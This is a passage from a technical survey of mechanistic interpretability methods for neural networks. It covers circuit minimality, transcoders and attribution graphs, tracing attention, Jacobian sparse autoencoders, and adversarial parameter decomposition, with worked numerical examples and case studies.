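| Cardinally minimal | no circuit with fewer parts works | v₁ |

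In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, the parts v₂ and v₃ are superfluous and cancel each other. A method that removes one part at a time can't detect that they are superfluous, because removing either one alone gives the wrong output.

If adding parts to a working circuit can never break it, then removing parts one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one that contains no smaller working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding parts never breaks a circuit that passes a stricter test. A circuit passes this test only if it gives the right output for every combination of values that the omitted parts can take. Putting a part back gives it one of the values that the test already covered, so the circuit still passes.

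The search for the smallest circuit uses blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest selection that includes a part from each blocking set is therefore a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs, the circuit from the step-by-step algorithm was exactly this small, which proves that no smaller one exists. It doesn't prove that the circuit is unique, since other circuits may have the same size.

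### Is there a fact about the mechanism?

A network can produce a behaviour in one definite way even if several circuits fit that behaviour equally well. Sixteen of the XOR network's circuits compute x₂, for example. Setting v₂ to 0 in the full network changes its output to x₁ ⊕ x₂, so v₂ affects the output even though the circuit consisting of v₁ alone omits it. Every experiment of this sort has a definite result. Each of the 16 circuits is enough to compute x₂ when the other parts are set to zero, and they conflict only if someone presents one of them as the whole mechanism.

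The smallest circuit can be unique under a stricter definition, which requires a circuit to give the right output even when each omitted part independently takes any value that it has on some input. Omitting any one of v₁ to v₅ could then flip the output, so a circuit must contain all five. Only v₆ is optional, because it is always 0. The smallest circuit is therefore unique, but it includes every part that varies, so a unique explanation may be too large to be useful.

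He and colleagues argue that mechanisms are real by comparing a recurrent network with a simple chain of units. The two systems have the same relation between input and output after two steps, so no number of tests of that relation can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials. For the copying task, Makou and colleagues likewise conclude that their many circuits are samples of one mechanism. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

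A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. If another part of the network can produce the same behaviour, disabling the circuit may not remove it. Anyone who wants to remove the behaviour therefore has to check that it disappears when the circuit is disabled, and many tests of sufficiency don't include this check.

These replies are less convincing for interpretations. Researchers can agree on every activation and the result of every intervention on single units, and still disagree about which algorithm the units carry out. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that several algorithms can pass the same alignment test perfectly, so repeating the test would not help researchers choose between them. One response is to accept any interpretation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. This is enough for someone who wants to control the network, and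 two interpretations that predict the same effects for every intervention may not differ in any way that matters. But interpretations that have only passed the same limited test may predict different effects for interventions that nobody has tried, and those experiments could distinguish between them.

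## Tracing influence between learned features

Circuits made of whole blocks are rarely specific to a task, and the neurons in circuits made of neurons often have several meanings. If a network represents its features as directions across many units, researchers can try to learn those directions and trace influence between them instead.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, it computes

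s = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

The list s has one activation for each feature and is much longer than x. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while penalising large activations in s, so most activations are zero on any given token. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

An SAE describes what the model represents at one point, but it doesn't show how an MLP block turns some features into others. A feature before the block affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, and the gradient between the two features changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one sentence may show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would also activate it or whether Polish surnames always do.

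They therefore train a transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but learns to reproduce the output of the MLP block from the block's input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the activations z)

The constant λ sets how strongly training favours sparse activations over accuracy. Each feature now has an encoder e, the direction it reads from the stream, and a decoder d, the direction it writes. Because the residual stream adds up everything written to it, feature i in one layer contributes

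z_i × (d_i · e_j)

to the sum that determines whether feature j in a later layer turns on. The first factor depends on the text, while the second, the virtual weight, is the same for every text. If d_i is (1, 2, 0) and e_j is (0.5, 0.5, 1), the virtual weight is 1.5, and an activation of 2 adds 3 to feature j's sum.

The same calculation works for the vectors of the input tokens. For one feature in the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the highest scores were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From the weights alone, Dunefsky and colleagues could guess that the feature responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones. They also inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with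 Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a similar way to build circuits from transcoders and attention heads.

### Features that write to several layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied this idea to whole language models at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The estimated MLP output at layer ℓ adds up the contributions of all features up to that layer:

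ŷ_ℓ = Σ (over layers k ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(k→ℓ) a_k

Here a_k is the list of feature activations at layer k. A JumpReLU function computes them, leaving a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and setting it to zero otherwise. The largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

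Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations because their features can write to several layers. Models often amplify the same information in one layer after another, and ordinary transcoders need a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in layer 1, and the average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The shorter graph omits this interaction, so it misdescribes the original model if the model does work this way.

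The training takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and over 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others while the model processed one prompt. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, its attention weights and the divisors in its normalisation steps.
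2. Replace the output of each MLP block with the transcoder's estimate plus an error term, which is the difference between the true output and the estimate.
3. Hold the attention weights, the divisors and the error terms fixed at their recorded values. The result is called the local replacement model.
4. Create a node for every active feature at every token position, every input token, every error term and the most likely output tokens.
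5. Draw an edge from each source to each later target, with a value equal to the source's activation times the virtual weight. The virtual weight now adds up all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
7. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

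On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. The features' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left, so the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where the errors come from.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and a very small graph has the invented values below. Tokens and errors count as having an activation of 1.

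| Edge | Activation | Virtual weight | Value | Share of the target's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| token "Dallas" → feature "Texas" | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| error A → feature "Texas" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| token "capital" → feature "say a capital" | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| feature "Texas" → output "Austin" | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| feature "say a capital" → output "Austin" | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| error B → output "Austin" | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0.2 |

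The "Texas" feature has an activation of 8 + 2 = 10, and the score for "Austin" is 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. The "Texas" feature is active at the position of "Dallas", so it can influence the last position only through attention. Its virtual weight of 0.5 could be the product of an attention weight of 0.25 and a factor of 2 from the matrices.

For pruning, one takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the total for its target, which gives the shares in the last column. A node's influence on the output is the sum over its paths of the products of these shares. "Dallas" has an influence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, "capital" has 0.3, and the two errors have 0.1 and 0.2. If A is the matrix of all shares, the influence of every node on every other is

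A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

so nobody has to list the paths. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This removes about nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges, though hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. They then group similar features by hand.

According to the small graph, switching off the "Texas" feature should lower the score for "Austin" from 6 to 1. The effect of removing the "Dallas" token is less certain because it depends on whether the "Texas" feature stays on. The feature's sum would fall from 10 to 2, which would lower the score by 4 if the feature stays on, or by 5 if its threshold is 3 and it turns off. Like the slopes in the four-unit network, the edges don't show whether a change will turn a feature off.

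In real models, such tests often give the expected result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment where replacing the "Texas" feature with one for California made the model answer "Sacramento". For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

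Once a transcoder exists, the graphs are quick to compute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that this takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

### How much the graphs account for

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from input tokens. In the small graph it is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The completeness score is the average share of a node's inputs that come from tokens or features, weighted by the node's influence. The output has a share of 0.8 and counts fully, the "Texas" feature has 0.8 and counts half, and the "say a capital" feature has 1 and counts 0.3, so the average is 0.83. Completeness is more lenient because it counts the later steps of a path that starts at an error.

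For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the research model's cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37.

A stricter test leaves out the error terms and lets attention run normally. In this test, with the largest dictionary for the research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not raise this figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports agreement on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from one narrow set of tasks. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found little damage when transcoders replaced only the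 late layers of an image model, but performance fell when they replaced every layer at every position.

A transcoder learns new weights instead of dividing up the network's own, so an attribution graph primarily explains the replacement. The replacement can produce the same outputs as the original network through a different mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a replacement with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that do not occur, so intervening on the original network helps check the replacement's mechanism.

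Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse in this comparison, even though they reconstruct activations better.

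The tests of individual graphs are also less demanding than they may appear. With attention frozen, a change to one feature almost has to affect the next as the graph shows, because the same fixed weights determine both the link in the graph and the measured effect. Only effects further downstream really test the graph. The researchers usually changed groups of features at once and picked the range of layers with the largest effect. To change the answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, which suggests that the features captured only part of the mechanism.

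### What the graphs leave out

Each graph covers a single prompt. The virtual weights apply to all prompts, but many of them are interference weights. In the research model, a significant proportion of even the largest positive virtual weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues obtained mostly interpretable weights when they considered only the features active on two-digit addition.

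The graph omits inactive features, even though their inactivity can affect the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for well-known people suppress these. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to know why the features for declining to answer are inactive. They can find those features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented name, but they need to suspect this mechanism first.

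Errors can also hide most of a computation. When a user requested malware in scrambled capital letters, almost all nodes on those tokens were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Features can be narrower than the concept a person has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

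### Explaining attention

Freezing attention weights is a serious limitation when the main question is why a head attends where it does. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows only that information came from the earlier "Sally" through a head that attended to it, not why the head attended to that word.

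Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, divide the attention score itself among features. A head computes the score from the stream at two positions: the query, where it collects information, and the key, where the information is. If u_i and v_j are the directions of the query's and the key's features, and a_i and b_j are their activations, then

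score = Σ (over all pairs i, j) a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

where W_QK combines the head's two matrices for queries and keys. A query feature with activation 2 and a key feature with activation 3 add 3 to the score if the factor in brackets is 0.5.

The method also requires finding which heads carry each edge. Between distant layers, the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer. However, the edges through MLP blocks are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

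In the example, the relevant heads tended to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the features for such names from the keys of these heads, roughly 3–10% of all heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how the model checks whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads attend strongly when the two words fit together, and others when they don't. They found no clear evidence that the model works out the right colour and compares it with the stated one, as one might expect. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

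Scores are still only part of an explanation, since positions compete for attention and a head may attend to one because the others had low scores. Researchers have to look for such cases by hand. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining what individual heads do over many texts.

### Making the connections sparse

An ordinary SAE makes few features active at a time, but each of them may still depend on many features in the layer before. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP block and one on its output, and penalise the connections between them. The Jacobian J is the table of slopes that gives, for each output feature i and input feature j, how fast i changes with j. The loss is

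error of the input SAE + error of the output SAE + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

Both SAEs keep only the k largest activations on each token.

Computing the whole Jacobian would be impractical. With 32,000 features on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But if only 32 features are active on each side, just 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token matter. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications. In their test, training a pair of SAEs this way took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so a pair takes only slightly longer than two SAEs trained separately.

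In the Pythia models tested, the connections were much sparser than between ordinary SAEs, while reconstruction was only slightly worse and the features were about equally interpretable. The function from input features to output features was also mostly linear, so its slopes are a good guide here.

Since the penalty rewards sparse connections, finding them is weak evidence that the model has them. Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on a transformer with random weights and obtained much less sparsity, which suggests that some of the trained model's sparsity comes from what it has learned. The method shows which input features an output feature depends on, whereas a transcoder feature shows only that the block computes something related to a concept. So far the method covers one MLP block at a time and cannot trace a path through a whole model.

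### Neurons among the learned features

The Jacobian can also be used to test whether a transcoder computes its outputs in the same way as the MLP block it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applies this test to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

They found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with matching read and write directions. In late layers, these features account for over half of all feature activations. They also account for almost all the agreement between the transcoder's slopes and those of the MLP block. In Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP block had a cosine of only about 0.3. The features that copy neurons reached the same 0.3 on their own, while all the others together reached about 0.05. At a cosine of 0.3, the transcoder's slopes account for only 9% of the squared size of the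 block's slopes, even after the best rescaling.

Features that do not copy neurons also depend more on the random start of training than those that do. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders, each with a million features, from different random starts. Only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and roughly half of those copied neurons. In one of their two training set-ups, the features that did not copy neurons often stayed close to their random starting directions.

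*Circuit Tracing* reported that neurons were worse than transcoders on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result when they set all but the most active neurons to zero. But after they trained one linear map to correct the output, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns may therefore improve reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

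Attribution graphs may still work in practice because they contain so many features that copy neurons. In one addition task, removing these features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features that wrote to the same part of the stream had a strong effect. A successful intervention on these features would be no evidence that the rest of the dictionary is faithful.

Neurons don't replace learned features entirely. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that responded to a given common two-word phrase for about three quarters of the phrases, but they almost never found a neuron that did. They are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases as separate features.

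Their evidence against cross-layer transcoders is weaker. In two small models, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They suggest that the connections across layers are unfaithful, but a feature that combines many neurons could be faithful without resembling any one of them. They measured only slopes, so they don't know how well the same transcoders would predict the effects of larger interventions.

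## Decomposing weight matrices into simpler parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's own weight matrices into parts that add up to the originals, whereas a transcoder learns new weights. Ideally, each part does one job and the network needs only a few parts for any input, so a researcher can study just those few. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The fact may involve neurons in several layers, but they expect it to correspond to a single part. Removing that part should not change the network's output on inputs that don't depend on the fact.

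### Rank-one subcomponents

In current methods, the parts are rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each is the product of two vectors, u and v. For an input x, the subcomponent uvᵀ outputs (v · x)u. It measures how strongly x points along the read direction v, and writes the direction u with that strength. The whole weight matrix is the sum

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition (SVD) produces a sum of this form for any matrix, but its read directions are at right angles to each other, and so are its write directions, so it can't have more parts than the rank of the matrix. That is too few if features are in superposition. The table compares two ways of splitting the matrix that stores three features as a triangle in two dimensions.

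| Decomposition | Reads from the three features | Writes to the two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| SVD, part 1 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| SVD, part 2 | (0, 0.87, −0.87) | (0, 1) |
| By feature, part 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| By feature, part 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| By feature, part 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Both decompositions sum to the same matrix. When only feature 2 is active, both SVD parts contribute to the output, and each also responds to other features. In the decomposition by feature, only one of the three parts contributes. The SVD is also not unique here, because its two parts have equal singular values and any rotation of them is equally valid. SVD uses only the matrix, but how useful a part is depends on which inputs occur and what later layers do with the output.

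Parameter decomposition therefore allows more subcomponents than the rank and trains them for their effect on the network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The decomposition is minimal, so the network needs as few parts as possible on any input.
- It is mechanistically faithful, which means that one can remove the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
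- Each part is as simple as possible.

### From attributions to random masks

The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Its parts were not yet rank-one matrices, and each was a complete set of weights for the whole network. For each input, training went through three steps:

1. Estimate from gradients how much each part contributes to the output.
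2. Add up the k parts with the highest estimates and run the network with this sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the parts so that the output moves closer to the original network's.

One more loss made the parts add up to the original weights, and another penalised high-rank parts. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one part per feature in the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues. The network with 50 ReLU units and 100 features, also among the three, is a less certain test because of the accidental mixing in its training targets.

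The method had three problems. Ten thousand parts took ten thousand times as much memory as the network itself. The researcher had to choose k, the number of parts needed per input, which is normally unknown, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients can also give wrong estimates of importance, as they did in the four-unit network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three in June 2025. They switched to rank-one subcomponents, which take up far less memory. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, while a subcomponent of it needs only 3,840 numbers. Small trained networks replaced the gradients and the choice of k. For each subcomponent and input, they predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay, and if g is 0, one should be able to remove any fraction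 of it. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. One loss compares the output of the masked network with the original output. Another penalises high values of g, because otherwise the predictor could set every g to 1 and nothing would ever be removed.

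The stochastic method decomposed the earlier toy networks and two harder ones on which the attribution-based method had failed. But random masks were too weak a test on language models.

### Parts that cancel

Suppose an output is the sum of contributions from three parts: A adds 5, B subtracts 5 and C adds 2.

| Parts kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 |
| C | 2 |
| A and C | 7 |
| B and C | −3 |
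| half of A, and C | 4.5 |

Removing A and B together leaves the output at 2, so if we removed all supposedly unneeded parts at once, we would conclude that only C matters. The other rows show that the network also depends on A and B, because each offsets the other. Both count as important if unneeded parts must be removable in any combination.

Without this requirement, a decomposition can also reproduce every output without explaining how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate part for every training text, built to give the right output on that text when all the other parts are removed. One more part, which no text needs, makes the parts add up to the original weights. The result is a lookup table, and it fails as soon as some of the other parts are left switched on, because they interfere with the output. The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations.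 If one set of parts explains the first text and another set explains the second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

Random masks easily reveal the cancellation between A and B, but they are much less likely to reveal cancellation among many parts. Suppose 50 parts each add 1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 1. With random masks, the contributions still mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 3. The worst masks keep all the positive parts and remove all the negative ones, which gives an error of 50, and random sampling would almost never produce an error close to that.

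Adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire published in 2026, uses gradient ascent to search for such masks, making the error as large as possible within the limits set by the importance values. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictor to keep the error small even under these masks. It can do this by marking A and B as important, or by finding different subcomponents that don't rely on cancelling.

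An unlimited search would be too strict. In a network with superposition, many circuits that are irrelevant to an input still add a little interference, with random signs. The 100 parts above could be interference of this kind, and keeping only the positive ones would ruin an output the network normally gets right. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore prevent the optimiser from fitting its masks to one text. During training, it carries the masks over from one batch of texts to the next and updates them for only three steps per batch. In tests, all texts in a batch share the same masks. The researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer to how strong the search should be.

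### The five losses

The adversarial method trains the subcomponents with five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | a change in the output under the worst masks the optimiser finds | mechanistic faithfulness |
| Stochastic reconstruction | a change in the output under random masks | mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance | the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and token positions | minimality |
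| Frequency | gᵖ × log₂(1 + the sum of gᵖ for that subcomponent over the batch) | simplicity |
| Remainder | the squared difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents | adding up to the original |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When p is small, the importance loss is close to a count of the subcomponents in use. A remainder matrix holds whatever the subcomponents leave out of W, so the subcomponents and the remainder always sum exactly to W. The remainder's importance is defined as zero, so the masks can remove it too.

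The frequency loss is new in this version. In some decompositions, a subcomponent did two unrelated jobs, one when its input pointed along the read direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. Splitting such a subcomponent in two doesn't lower the importance loss, because one subcomponent that is important at 8 positions adds 8 to the loss, and so do two that are important at 4 positions each. With the frequency loss, the single subcomponent adds 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25, while the two together add 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 19, so splitting lowers the loss.

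The stochastic version predicted each subcomponent's importance with a separate tiny network, which received only that subcomponent's activation. The adversarial version replaces these networks with one large transformer, which receives the activations entering every weight matrix and predicts all the importance values together. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

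### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They decomposed 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed in use. An average of 205 subcomponents, about 2% of those in use, had an importance above zero at a given token position.

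The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. Using all the subcomponents without the remainder gave a loss of 2.72, and random masks raised it to 2.84. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training. A good deal of what the model learned therefore depends on subcomponents that the method classifies as unneeded.

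Under adversarial masks, the results depend heavily on how long the optimiser searches. The KL divergence between the masked and original models' predictions is zero when they match and grows as they differ. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so the decomposition is robust only to a weak search. Some of the divergence may come from interference that an optimiser can always exploit, but Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible.

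They also compared the decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks at once. For the same number of active parts, the subcomponents raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, under three ways of counting parts. This comparison favours the subcomponents because they were trained to reproduce the model's output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the output as well, the subcomponents no longer consistently did better. But these transcoders, unlike the subcomponents, did worse when tested under conditions that differed from their training.

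The number of parts in use is also more stable than in a transcoder. When a transcoder gets a larger dictionary, it tends to split broad features into narrower ones, and the number of features in use grows almost in proportion. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, and the number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. To test interpretability, they asked a language model to pick out the one text that did not activate a given part. The model did about equally well for subcomponents and for ordinary transcoder features, provided that importance values below 0.1 counted as inactive.

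### Attention spread over several heads

Each layer of the model has six attention heads, and researchers usually study heads one at a time. A subcomponent of the query or key matrix can extend over all six, because the matrices for the separate heads are blocks of one larger matrix. For a given head, the score between a query position with activations x and a key position with activations y is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

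score = Σ (over all pairs c, d) (v_c · x)(u_cᵀ R u_d)(v_d · y)

Here c is a query subcomponent, d is a key subcomponent, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. We can compute the middle factor from the weights, without running the model on any text, to see which pairs of subcomponents interact and at what distances.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. In several heads, their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, which suggests that the pair makes these heads attend to the previous few tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent in the layer made no visible difference. One head gives about 60% of its attention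 to the previous token, so a researcher studying heads individually would have labelled it the "previous token head" and missed that other heads share the mechanism.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries, which is important on 16% of tokens. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary, over a range that varies by head.

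In a third example, a query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. Two key subcomponents respond to those earlier words, and they interact with the query subcomponent mostly in one attention head and less in another. Together they form a crude detector for phrases such as "it is" and "there are", which often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

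### Pronouns and brackets

To follow a computation through the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues build an attribution graph between subcomponents. Each edge's value is the derivative of the later subcomponent's activation with respect to the earlier one's, multiplied by the earlier one's activation and importance. The derivative includes only routes that do not pass through other subcomponents. Hundreds of subcomponents are important on even a simple prompt, so before building the graph, the researchers train new importance values for a single prediction, again using adversarial and random masks.

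After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The graph for this prediction has 150 subcomponents. In one of its two main paths, the first MLP block passes on information about women from "princess", and attention in the last layer moves it to the position of "lost". Removing one subcomponent at the end of this path changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts from "lost", which the third MLP block uses to make a pronoun more likely.

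The researchers then repeated the selection without adversarial or random masks, removing all the unneeded subcomponents together. Only six were left, almost all from the two main paths.

| | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "her", all others removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| With random masks on the others | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| With adversarial masks on the others | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

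The six subcomponents do very well on the usual test of sufficiency, and even give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. But they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words, and those parts dominate the prediction when the masks leave some of them on. Random masks did not reveal this. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much circuit research has the same weakness, since it usually removes everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. The six subcomponents still help explain how "her" gets its support, but they explain poorly why the model ranks it above the alternatives.

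The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess graph at the same positions. It lacks the path that carries femaleness. The smaller graph for "prince" again has six subcomponents. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his", so male pronouns may be the default. The exact sizes of these graphs mean little because they depend on a penalty that the researchers set by hand, to 0.09 for "princess" and 0.05 for "prince".

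In the other case study, the model is given the prompt "< u , v" and predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. The graph has 158 subcomponents, many of them specialised in closing brackets. Two in the MLP blocks of the third and fourth layers contribute most to the prediction. Removing one lowers the probability to 0.243, removing the other lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. With both removed, the model favours other closing symbols, so it still detects that something is open but not which kind of bracket.

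Attention brings information about the open bracket to the last position in two stages. In the second layer, the information arrives through general attention to recent tokens and boundaries. It then helps trigger a more specific query for opening symbols in the third layer.

Removing the second layer's contribution from the full model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Under adversarial masks, the same removal in the graph gives a similar probability, 0.021. If one instead keeps only the subcomponents in the graph, this removal leaves the probability at about 1.000, which would suggest that the second layer's attention is irrelevant. Here only the adversarial test correctly predicts what happens in the original model.

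The graphs explain the computation only partly. They record how strongly one subcomponent influences another on one prompt, but nobody could calculate the output from them without the original model. They also rely on gradients, so they underestimate influence through an attention head whose attention weights are close to 0 or 1.

### Editing the model by hand

A subcomponent has separate read and write directions, so an edit should be able to change what the model does in a situation without changing how it recognises the situation. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after ":" or ";", without changing what it predicts after colons and semicolons elsewhere.

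They found six subcomponents in the third MLP block that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character in other contexts. In one of them, they replaced the write direction u with

−α × (the direction that raises the score of "o")

where α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons, and the two negatives cancel. The edit raised the probability of "o" after the first character of an emoticon, as intended.

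For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common method that adds a small trainable matrix to a model's weights. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples was better on both counts. They call the experiment cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents. So far, the decomposition method's advantages in editing are that it needs no labelled examples and lets a person see what has changed.

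### Decomposing only what one needs

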